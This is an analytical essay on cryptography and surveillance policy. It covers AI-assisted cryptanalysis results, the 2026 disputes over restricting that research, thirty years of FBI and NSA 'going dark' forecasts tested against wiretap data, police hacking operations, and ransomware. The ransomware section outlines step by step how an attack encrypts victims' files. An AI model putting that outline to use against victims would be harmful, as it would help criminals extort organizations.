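AI has made this kind of scrutiny faster and cheaper. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next set of post-quantum signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength.

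Halving the strength in bits cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. A system rated at 128 bits would fall to 64 bits, and a thousand of the machines in the table could search all 2^64 keys in about seven months. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it, which kept a weak design out of use.

The factoring of RSA-896, a challenge number 896 bits long, in September involved an older threat, a known attack becoming easier to carry out. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long, according to the news site PostQuantum in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026). On September 3, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit challenge number with the company's coding agent, and sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with Claude.

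The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, the length the National Research Council's committee had thought appropriate in 1996. Longer RSA keys still defend well against this kind of progress.

Anthropic's next results, published on November 30, concerned the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared them with several outside cryptographers, who responded as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain "structured" lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. As these lattices grow, the attacker's work increases much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

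As a simplified example, suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(log n), with the logarithm in base 2. When n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the old attack goes from 2^1,024 steps to 2^2,048, while the new one goes only from 2^100 to 2^121. The real algorithm has the same general form when the number of structured components stays fixed, but it also has enormous overhead that this formula leaves out.

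Those requirements make the attack useless at present. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. The earlier attacks need much less computation but are still far beyond anyone's reach. ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by adding more fixed-size components, so the new algorithm's advantage for very large components does not apply to them directly.

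Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. But CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that ordinary computers can run in slightly less than exponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain search problems have no such shortcut.

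Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, recommends that anyone already using these standards do nothing for now, since a mistake made while rushing to change systems is a greater danger than the attack. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support and using hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both.

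### The weaknesses disclosed in December

On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The agency named neither the companies nor the vulnerable algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*).

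Engineers tried to work out the rest from the NSA's guidance, which asked operators to look for several methods, including most elliptic curves smaller than 384 bits. The engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the common 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already required the larger curves. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, similarly warned that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from its list is not necessarily insecure.

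In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, but they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates.

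Two days later the New York Times reported that the discoveries involved "a serious mathematical attack" on elliptic-curve cryptography, and that the attack would work without a quantum computer. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays the newspaper's account that Anthropic found the attack in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. One of the newspaper's sources said the attack appeared to affect only a weaker version of the method. This fits Valsorda's inference but doesn't confirm it, because the curves affected and the resources an attack would require remain unpublished.

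No one has reported a theft of data by this route. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said there was no current concern that criminals could carry out the attack. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The main effects so far have been indirect. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla brought forward their plans to change methods.

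### The dispute over restricting the research

According to VandeHei, the administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused it. They also described rules that the NSA was considering, as reported in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The rules would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, reduce commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses, and let the NSA see significant findings first.

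The NSA disputed that it was holding back technology and said it was working with the laboratories to defend against foreign threats while advancing research, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). One US official told the New York Times that the agency did not believe it had the legal authority to impose binding restrictions. The laboratories may have their own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions.

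Anthropic also adopted a new policy that forbids customers to use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that cryptography relies on. The company expects this to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, but says it may block some legitimate work in number theory and the design of new cryptography. The small percentage is weak evidence that little of this work will be blocked, since cryptographers are a tiny share of Claude's users.

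There is a good case for keeping the attack itself secret for a while. A mathematical method can fit in a short paper, and nobody can withdraw it once it is published. Replacing the affected systems will take years, so attackers could use the method long before most defenders had finished. The government now wants to restrict a tool for reading messages, unlike the controls of the 1990s, which restricted a tool for protecting them.

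Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts the need for careful disclosure but objects to slowing discovery itself, because adversaries could make the same discoveries and because cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks. She is a Turing Award winner and a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval in the same statement that announced tighter safeguards on their models.

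Paul Grubbs is much angrier in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026). He argues that engineers need the best models to understand the new weaknesses, find vulnerable systems and design replacements. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while small firms and independent researchers get none. He fears that in the long run the NSA could strangle academic cryptography, which he says it has sought to do at various times for half a century. Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also argues that limiting the search for flaws would leave Americans and their government more exposed.

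Much depends on how soon someone else would find the same attack. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the anonymous sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If OpenAI reached the result in November without Anthropic's help, that also suggests others could.

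However, someone with a good enough model must still choose the right problem and pay for the computing to find the attack. Withholding the method may therefore keep it from criminals for much longer than from China. Even a few months' delay would help if the most important systems changed encryption methods in that time.

The case for stopping the search is weaker. Governments and companies are about to move an enormous amount of data to lattice-based methods, and the models best able to test those methods are restricted. If structured lattices have a practical flaw, finding it before the move would be much better than finding it afterward.

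Giving the NSA the first look has a drawback because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and it could use a flaw for spying until others learn of it. The Dual EC affair gives people reason to worry about this. But the agency issued its public warning within about two months of the reported discovery, earlier than the companies had expected.

### Replacing the methods, and the messages already recorded

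Defenders can replace a broken method, provided that they can find and change every system that uses it. Most web servers and browsers already support one replacement, ML-KEM, according to Ryan, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. Signature methods are being replaced more slowly. The hardest machines to change are those whose owners can't update them, because the cryptography is built into equipment that may stay in service for decades.

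The NSA wants new equipment to have "cryptographic agility", meaning that its owner can swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the whole system. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027. For systems that can't change yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of existing methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

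Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, and Google is aiming for 2029. Otto reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 overall but must protect key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031.

Migrating to a new encryption method can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. Someone who recorded an encrypted conversation in 2020 also recorded the public values that the two sides used to agree on a key. If he later learns to solve the mathematical problem behind those values, he can work out the key and read the conversation, even if both sides changed methods years earlier. The NSA warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum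 Cryptography Advisory*). American officials worry in particular about data that China has stolen over the past 15 years or so.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this danger. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to migrate and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old method. Some of the information will be exposed if:

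x + y > z

If medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs five years to migrate, an attack that becomes practical at any time in the next 25 years will expose some of them. Valsorda therefore advises changing key exchange methods first. Forged signatures, by contrast, are mainly a danger while other people's systems still accept the old signature method, so replacing that method in time can prevent most of the harm.

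The cost of each attack will also limit how much anyone can read. Many modern systems use a new key for every conversation and then delete it, so an attacker has to break each key separately. If breaking one is expensive, a spy agency will have to choose its targets carefully. If it costs little, the agency could work through its whole archive of recorded messages. People whose messages are in that archive can replace a password or a card number, but they can't change a medical history or the name of an informant.

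## What officials predicted and what investigators then met

In the 1990s, officials who defended the export controls told Congress what the police and the NSA would lose if encryption spread. We can now compare their warnings with about thirty years of evidence, but many of the warnings are hard to prove wrong because they had no date.

### The warnings

Louis Freeh, who directed the FBI from 1993 to 2001, made the best-known forecasts. In March 1995 he told a House subcommittee that powerful encryption was "becoming commonplace." Unless someone resolved the problem "soon," he said, police would no longer be able to decipher criminals' telephone calls, and he doubted they would ever recover from the loss. His words appear in *Efforts to Ban Encryption*, a set of excerpts published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposed his proposals.

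Freeh (1996) was blunter the next year, telling senators in *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety* that without prompt decryption the police could not "effectively investigate or prosecute society's most dangerous felons." He also warned that if the United States freed encryption exports, other countries might respond by restricting imports.

In July 1997 Freeh (1997), in *Encryption*, predicted that widespread encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism." This time he gave figures, reporting that encryption had frustrated five of the FBI's court-approved intercepts in 1995 and twelve in 1996. Over three years, computer cases involving encryption or a password had risen from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 percent of the total. His examples of the harm included the spy Aldrich Ames and a bomb plotter whose laptop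 police had seized in Manila, but investigators had decrypted the files in both cases.

The NSA's warnings were about foreign intelligence. Its director, Mike McConnell (1994), said only that encryption "can disrupt" the agency's work in *Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Technology and the Law Subcommittee*, which is too vague to check against what happened. The agency's deputy director, William Crowell (1996), was more specific in *Testimony House Committee on the Judiciary Hearing on H.R. 3011*. He said that tens of millions of software products already contained encryption but few people used it. He expected hundreds of millions of people to use it only once there was an infrastructure to distribute keys and vouch for their owners, and he wanted that infrastructure to include key recovery.

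Barbara McNamara, who held the same post three years later, opposed a bill that would have lifted controls on most encryption exports at once. In *Statement for the Record*, McNamara (1999) said lifting them would "ultimately result in the loss of essential intelligence reporting" and that much crucial information "could quickly become unavailable."

The main condition of Freeh's prediction was met, because the government never made key recovery compulsory. McNamara's was met only in part, because some export controls survived the changes of 2000. Both agencies wanted Congress to side with them against industry, which gave them a reason to stress the danger. But they also had classified evidence they could not show in public.

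### Denning and Baugh count the cases

In 1997 Dorothy Denning, the Georgetown computer scientist who had defended the Clipper chip, tried to find out how often encryption hindered investigations. She worked with William Baugh, a former assistant director of the FBI who was by then an executive at a defense contractor. They emailed a questionnaire to an association of high-tech crime investigators and to an intelligence mailing list, and asked the FBI and other contacts for cases.

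The sample was not random, because investigators who had struggled with encryption had more reason to reply than those who had never seen it. The survey also left out national security cases because the information was classified. Even so, Denning and Baugh (1997) reported in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they heard about. Suspects handed over their keys, or police found the key on a disk, guessed a password or convicted the suspect with other evidence.

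*Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) describes many of these cases. Ames had protected his files with the password KOLOKOL, his Russian code name, and an investigator opened them with commercial software. In 1995, Amsterdam police seized a gang member's computer and could not read part of its disk. They had enough other evidence to convict him, and when somebody decrypted that part in 1997, it held little of interest. The head of AccessData, a company that recovered locked files, said it succeeded with 80 to 85 percent of the encryption in common commercial programs, usually by finding a weakness outside the cipher.

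Investigators also failed to break encryption in some cases. In a fraud that allegedly took more than $60 million from at least 300 victims, they broke only two of the three encryption systems they encountered. A university's police dropped an investigation because they could not open a professor's files. Even successful decryption could take months or years, and in a few cases it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

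Denning and Baugh started from the FBI's guess that encryption had turned up in 5 or 6 percent of 2,000 computer cases in 1996. From this they calculated that there were 250 to 500 such cases in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide, increasing by 50 to 100 percent a year. At those rates, 500 cases would grow to between 2,500 and 8,000 in four years. They could not estimate how often wiretaps met encryption because nobody had collected the data.

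The FBI began counting its computer cases properly in April 1998. By December it had 299 reports, of which 12 (4 percent) mentioned encryption and 60 (20 percent) mentioned passwords. Denning and Baugh offered three explanations for the low encryption share. The estimate for 1996 may have been too high, the early reports may have been unrepresentative, or computers may have been spreading to criminals who did not know how to encrypt. In the last case, the number of encrypted files could have been growing while their share stayed the same.

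The FBI's *Encryption* (June 1999) nevertheless put the share of cases with "encryption and/or password protection" at about 20 percent, up from 2 percent four years earlier. Denning and Baugh's breakdown suggests that most of these cases involved only a password, which police could often guess or remove. The bureau expected another large increase after the release of Windows 2000, which would let people encrypt files with a few clicks.

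The survey also affected Denning's views, although accounts differ on how much. In *Declaration on Encryption Policy*, Denning (1997) insisted that her position had not changed. Eight weeks later, in *Encryption expert revises views*, the journalist Simson Garfinkel (1997) reported that she had backed away from her belief that controls on strong encryption were essential. She told him she was "in a greater state of questioning about what we should do."

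These statements conflict less than the headline suggests, because she had lost confidence in one remedy but still expected encryption to become a bigger problem. In June she already opposed restrictions on encryption inside the United States and thought criminals' current use of it did not justify compulsory key recovery. She still supported voluntary key recovery and wanted a tested system ready in case the problem grew. By September she and Baugh were telling senators that the country was at the "leading edge" of what could become a serious threat.

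### What the wiretap reports show

American law requires the courts to publish figures on criminal wiretaps every year, and since 2000 these have included the number of wiretaps that encountered encryption. The table combines state and federal cases, except where noted.

| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps that stayed unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | 109 | 0 |
| 2012 | 15 | 4 |
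| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2016 (state only) | 57 | 48 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

The figures up to 2012 come from The Verge's *Government wiretaps were foiled by encryption for the first time in 2012*. Those for 2015 come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016), and those for 2016 from the security company Sophos. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles all the reports, counted the cases for 2024, and its newest figures are in its *Wiretap Report 2025*.

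For twelve years, the courts reported no wiretap that encryption had defeated. Encryption defeated four of 3,395 wiretaps in 2012, or about 0.1 percent, and 486 of 1,735 in 2025, or 28 percent. The 2025 share rises to about 35 percent if we exclude the 329 wiretaps for which prosecutors filed no data.

Police also became much less able to get around the encryption they encountered. They read the messages in 11 of 15 cases in 2012, but in only 39 of 525 in 2025.

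These reports cover only criminal wiretaps, not those under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and they do not count locked phones or computers. They also omit wiretaps that nobody requested. When the low figures for 2015 came out, an FBI spokesman said that agents knew when they were likely to encounter encryption and did not "waste their time on fruitless endeavors" (The Washington Times, 2016).

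Wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, which fits that explanation, but there are others. Narcotics wiretaps accounted for nearly all of the fall. The courts attribute part of the latest drop to two causes: the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog the year before, and the Department of Homeland Security had changed its priorities.

Prosecutors may also count in different ways. A 2021 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, found that every county prosecutor might be interpreting the reporting form differently, as quoted in the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping*.

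Most importantly, the figures do not show what happened to the investigations, including how often an unreadable message let a criminal go free. Being unable to read messages is a loss to the police, but they may still have heard a suspect's ordinary calls or found other evidence. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, even though there were 24 percent fewer wiretaps.

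### Why encryption became an obstacle so late

Few Americans used strong encryption in the 1990s, although it was legal and PGP was free. After the controls ended, use stayed low because encryption cost extra, was hard to set up and slowed computers down, according to an essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication.

Encryption was also of little use unless both people had it. For phone calls, both needed compatible devices, which cost several hundred dollars each in the late 1990s. Most investigators told Denning and Baugh that large criminal groups were not using much encryption, partly because they already felt safe from the police. Some groups evaded wiretaps by changing phones instead. A senior manager of the Cali drug cartel might use 35 cell phones in a day.

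Meanwhile, the telephone network was becoming easier to tap. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telephone companies to build wiretapping into their digital equipment. Swire and Ahmad (2012) explain in *Encryption and Globalization* that agents could then listen from their own offices. Digital cell phones encrypted calls only over the radio link to the nearest tower. This protected callers from eavesdroppers with radio scanners, but police with a court order could still intercept the conversation inside the company's network, where it was readable.

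Encryption built into popular products would end this arrangement, as Denning and Baugh had predicted in 1997. They thought the effect on police would depend on the encryption companies put in these products, especially when it came already installed, because criminals would then use it without having to do anything.

Automatic encryption began to spread on a large scale in 2014. That September, Apple released iPhone software that encrypted most of the phone's contents with a key derived partly from the owner's passcode, and said it could no longer unlock such phones for the police. Google soon adopted a similar policy for Android. In April 2016 WhatsApp, which had about a billion users, finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can undo. The app created and exchanged the keys automatically, so users did not need to know what a key was.

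Companies had a commercial reason to offer stronger encryption. According to The Cipher Brief, they did so because Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures had made foreign customers suspicious of American products.

The timing of the wiretap figures mostly fits this explanation. Investigators encountered encryption in 22 state wiretaps in 2014, 7 in 2015, 57 in 2016 and 238 in 2023. The early numbers are too small to conclude much from any one year, but the later growth is far too large to be chance.

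### The San Bernardino iPhone and the miscounted phones

The FBI calls this problem "going dark," meaning that it cannot get evidence that a court has authorized it to collect. Before the changes of 2014, the bureau used the phrase mainly for new internet services that had no built-in way to carry out a wiretap. Its general counsel, Valerie Caproni, told Congress in 2011 of a widening "gap between authority and capability." James Comey, who became director in 2013, applied the same argument to encrypted phones. By October 2015, however, he had said that the Obama administration would not ask for a law against them.

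By 2015, Mike McConnell had changed his mind. Roll Call's *Common Defense* (2015) reports that, twenty-one years after defending the Clipper chip as head of the NSA, he said police would adapt to encryption as they had once adapted to the telephone. He was no longer responsible for any agency, so he may have felt freer to say this, but he also had less to lose if he was wrong.

The dispute came to a head over one iPhone. On December 2, 2015, a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and then died in a gunfight with police. The husband left a locked phone that belonged to his employer, the county. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, but the phone imposed delays between guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections.

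Apple refused, arguing that the same software could open other people's phones and that other governments would demand it once it existed. The FBI replied that it wanted help with a single phone in a terrorism case. No court settled the question, because on March 28 the government withdrew its request, saying an outside party had shown it how to get in. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said getting in had cost $900,000. Press reports said the FBI found nothing important on the phone.

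In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI unit responsible for hacking suspects' devices had joined the search for a way to open the phone only shortly before the bureau went to court. By then, one of the unit's contractors was most of the way to finding one. The case shows that police may be able to open a phone that its maker cannot, but that doing so may take several months and a great deal of money.

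Two months after that report, the FBI had to withdraw its main statistic. Its director, Christopher Wray, had repeatedly said that in one year agents had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices they had legal authority to search. In May 2018 the bureau admitted that it had drawn the total from three databases and counted many phones more than once. The Washington Post reported an internal FBI estimate of about 1,200 devices.

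Even the lower figure was a hundred times the 12 frustrated intercepts Freeh had reported for 1996, though locked phones and intercepted calls are not strictly comparable. The problem had clearly grown, but for the second time the FBI had given policymakers a figure that made encryption look like a much more common obstacle than it was.

### How investigators adapted

Investigators who cannot read a message can still use its metadata. Swire and Ahmad point out that a mobile phone has to report its location to the network to receive calls, and that the resulting record can place a suspect at the scene of a crime or support an alibi. Records of calls and messages reveal a suspect's associates, including some the police did not know about.

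Police can also look for another copy of a phone's data. Many people back up their phones to a company's servers, and for years the company could usually read those backups and hand them over under a warrant. Apple gave the FBI the San Bernardino gunman's backups, but the latest was about six weeks old. The FBI might have obtained a newer one if the county had not reset the account's password at the bureau's request, which stopped the phone from backing up automatically again.

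Backups are becoming a less dependable source for investigators. In December 2022 Apple began offering end-to-end encryption for most of them. Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to such data, and Apple responded by withdrawing the feature from British users.

When no readable copy exists elsewhere, police may break into the device itself. Supporters call it lawful hacking when police use a flaw in a suspect's software with a court's permission. As early as 1999, Denning and Baugh described a product that secretly recorded what a suspect typed, took pictures of his screen and sent everything to the police over the internet. By 2020, more than 2,000 American police agencies had bought tools for extracting data from phones, according to the research group Upturn.

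But hacking can leave everyone else less secure. If the police report a flaw to the manufacturer, it will issue a patch and they will lose their access. If they keep the flaw secret, it remains in the phones of millions of people who are not suspected of anything, and criminals may also discover it.

The largest operations targeted companies that sold encrypted phones mainly to criminals. EncroChat, a service with about 60,000 users, sold modified Android phones that could send encrypted messages and erase their contents in an emergency. French and Dutch police gained access to its servers in France. From April 2020 they used those servers to install software that copied readable messages from the phones. EncroChat noticed in June and told its customers to throw their phones away.

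By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide, and authorities had seized or frozen almost €900 million, according to the European police agency Europol. Police had read about 115 million conversations without breaking their encryption.

With ANOM, the FBI went further and secretly ran the service. After the FBI shut down another company, Phantom Secure, in 2018, an informant offered the bureau a new encrypted phone he was developing for the same customers. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police had the phones send investigators a hidden copy of every message, with the means to decrypt it. Criminals recommended the phones to one another, and over 300 criminal groups eventually used more than 12,000 of them. Police had made more than 800 arrests by the time they revealed the operation in June 2021.

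ANOM gave the authorities a way into every conversation, as the Clipper chip would have done. Senator Leahy had objected that sophisticated criminals would avoid Clipper, but that objection did not apply to ANOM, because its customers thought they were paying for protection from the police.

Neither operation would be easy to repeat on an ordinary messaging app. Police could justify copying everything on EncroChat and ANOM because they believed nearly all the users were criminals, which they could not say of WhatsApp. Each operation also became public when the arrests began, giving the remaining criminals a reason to move to ordinary apps.

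### A golden age for surveillance?

Peter Swire and Ahmad argued in 2012 that agencies were in a "golden age for surveillance" rather than "going dark." They accepted that agencies were losing access to some messages, but said the agencies had gained far more from location records, lists of contacts and databases that together amounted to a file on each person's life. Neither Swire nor the article's funders were neutral. He had chaired the White House working group on encryption before the policy change of 1999, and the funders included Google, Intel and Microsoft.

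The argument is strong as a comparison with the past. A detective in 1990 could tap a suspect's home telephone but could not find out where the suspect had been every day for the past year. An essay in The Cipher Brief makes the same point about intelligence agencies. In the 1990s the FBI and NSA said that public encryption would be "the end of the world," in the essay's paraphrase, but they "ended up better off than before."

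But Swire and Ahmad wrote two years before phones began to encrypt their contents by default, when police could still read nearly everything they intercepted. The gains they listed have continued since then, but the losses have grown much larger.

Police also reply that these records are not a full substitute for conversations. Location data can show that two men met, but not whether they planned a murder. Denning and Baugh noted that a wiretap captures suspects' own words, which generally hold up better in court than the testimony of informants, who are often criminals themselves. A wiretap can also reveal a crime in time to stop it, whereas a phone that takes three months to unlock is too slow to help in a kidnapping.

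The newest official figures support part of this reply. In 2025, police failed to decrypt the messages in 93 percent of the American wiretaps where they encountered encryption, after spending time and money on each one. The average wiretap that year cost $92,963, including those that officers could not fully read. The most expensive, a 90-day drug investigation in Michigan, cost $2.8 million.

In January 2025 Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, told the Financial Times that technology companies had a social responsibility to give police access to encrypted messages. She compared the problem to standing outside a locked house with a search warrant, knowing that a criminal is inside. In June the European Commission published a plan for lawful access to data, which included giving Europol more advanced means of decryption from 2030. The plan is some evidence that the existing substitutes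 are inadequate, though agencies rarely say that their powers are sufficient.

The burden also falls more heavily on local police. The FBI could pay $900,000 to open one phone after a massacre, but a small police department investigating a burglary could not. The Cipher Brief article predicted that national agencies would manage but local police would have a harder time, and it argued that local police should have access to national decryption services. Extraction tools have since spread, which has helped, but they do not open every phone, and manufacturers keep fixing the flaws the tools rely on.

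Police generally know much more about a suspect than they did in 1990, but they more often cannot get the evidence they most want. Whether this harms an investigation depends on the crime. Drug dealers have to move goods and money, which leaves other traces. When the crime is mainly exchanging files or planning a future act, police may have few other sources of evidence.

### Which forecasts came true

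| Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC's excerpts from Freeh, 1995: police will soon be unable to decipher criminals' calls | No unreadable wiretaps in the courts' figures until 2012; 486 in 2025 | Late, and only partly right |
| Freeh, 1996: police will be unable to investigate or prosecute the most dangerous criminals effectively | Encryption stopped some investigations, but police continued to catch and convict such criminals | Wrong so far |
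| Freeh, 1996: other countries may restrict imports if the United States frees exports | India, China and Russia had restrictions in 2012; most rich democracies did not | Partly right |
| Freeh, 1997: encryption will "ultimately" devastate crime-fighting | No devastation in almost thirty years, but no deadline either | Untestable as worded |
| Crowell, 1996: few people will use encryption until an infrastructure supports it | Mass use came when products managed the keys automatically | Right, but without the key recovery he wanted |
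| Denning and Baugh, 1997: computer cases with encryption will grow by 50 to 100 percent a year | Nobody published a consistent count; the FBI's share was lower in 1998 than its estimate for 1996 | Untestable |
| Denning and Baugh, 1997: built-in encryption will determine the effect on police | The large increase followed default encryption on phones and apps | Right |
| FBI, 1999: cases will rise significantly with Windows 2000 | Wiretaps showed no such rise for over a decade, but they do not cover stored files | Untestable |
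| McNamara, 1999: much crucial intelligence could quickly disappear | The Cipher Brief's author judged the damage "minimal"; the full record is secret | Probably wrong about the speed, otherwise untestable |

The grade for Freeh's 1996 forecast is the most open to dispute. The US violent crime rate roughly halved between the early 1990s and the early 2020s, which would be surprising if police had lost their ability to deal with the most dangerous criminals. But crime rises and falls for many reasons, and it might have fallen further if police had been able to read more messages. We can still rule out an effect large enough to outweigh everything else that police and prosecutors do.

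The verdict on his 1995 forecast depends heavily on when it is made. Anyone checking the forecast in 2011 would have found twelve years of court reports without a single unreadable wiretap, and could reasonably have concluded that the FBI had imagined the problem. Many people did draw that conclusion from the low numbers. The Mercatus Center (2016), a research institute that favors free markets, described the share of wiretaps that encryption had complicated as "minuscule." This was correct for 2001 to 2014, but default encryption was already changing what police would find.

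Denning and Baugh made better predictions than the officials, largely because they asked how ordinary people would come to use encryption. Freeh assumed that dangerous criminals would adopt strong encryption once it was available. Most did not bother until it was built into their phones, which gave police nearly twenty years to develop other sources of evidence.

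## Ransomware and other harm done with encryption

Officials in the 1990s warned that criminals would use encryption to hide their own messages and files. None of the forecasts graded above was about criminals encrypting other people's files, which is what ransomware operators do before demanding payment for the key. This gives the defender's advantage to the criminal, who holds the key that the victim would have to guess.

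### How an attack works

1. The attackers get into the victim's network, often with a stolen password or an email that tricks an employee into running a program. They spread to as many machines as they can and try to destroy any backups.
2. The ransomware generates a fresh random key on the victim's machine and uses it to encrypt the files with a fast, ordinary cipher.
3. It then encrypts that key with the attackers' public key, which it carries inside it, and erases the original from memory. Only the locked copy remains.
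4. A note on the screen tells the victim how to contact the attackers and pay.
5. If the victim pays, the attackers use their private key to unlock the file key and send it back.

The victim's experts can read every line of the program. They will find the public key and the locked copy of the file key, but they can't unlock that copy without the private key, which never left the attackers' computers. Calculating the private key from the public key would mean solving the same mathematical problem that protects banks. Each victim has a different file key, so a victim who pays can't help the others.

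Victims sometimes recover their data because the criminals make mistakes. An early virus called One-Half kept its secret key in its own code, so anyone who studied the code could undo the damage. In 2014, after an international police operation against the CryptoLocker ransomware gang, two security companies obtained the gang's private keys and unlocked victims' files for free.

### A warning from 1996

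In *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (1996) described nearly all of these steps. Until then, experts could expect to undo anything a virus's author could undo, because they could capture a copy and learn everything it contained. Young and Yung realized that public-key encryption would let a virus do damage that only its author could undo. To test the idea, they built a working virus for Macintosh computers that took up less than seven kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds.

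They also expected trouble from electronic money, mainly because a virus could lock up someone's digital cash until the owner gave up half of it. In their version of the attack, the victim telephoned the virus writer, which would have been a risky way to collect a ransom.

Young and Yung recommended backups, antivirus software and tighter control over who could use the encryption tools on a computer. They warned that if operating systems included strong encryption, virus writers could use it without understanding cryptography. But their own virus contained its own encryption code, so controlling access to the computer's tools would not have stopped it.

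It is therefore hard to blame ransomware on the decision to lift the export controls. Two researchers had built the essential part of it from published methods while the controls were still in force, and a criminal abroad did not need an American product to do the same. The publication that mattered most was Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper, which also made secure online shopping possible.

Extortionists did not commonly use strong encryption until the early 2010s, so defenders had more than fifteen years' warning, but many did not act on it. Even some specialists overlooked this kind of misuse. Riebe, Kühn and colleagues (2022) wrote in *U.S. Security Policy* that cryptography did not seem to have both beneficial and harmful uses.

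### What victims pay

Ransomware gangs still collect mostly in bitcoin, according to Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. Bitcoin's ledger of payments is public, so the company can trace many of the ransoms. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis' estimate that victims paid $820 million in 2025, 8 percent less than the $892 million of 2024. Later revisions may erase that decline. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it as more payments came to light, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* says the 2025 figure will probably approach or exceed $900 million.

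Ransomware gangs claimed 50 percent more victims in 2025 than the year before, but the share who paid fell to 29 percent, from 79 percent in 2022. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organizations that had suffered an attack, puts the share who paid at 48 percent, but that figure covers only victims whose data was encrypted, and they have more reason to pay. Percentages based on the gangs' claims are also unreliable, since criminals have reasons to exaggerate.

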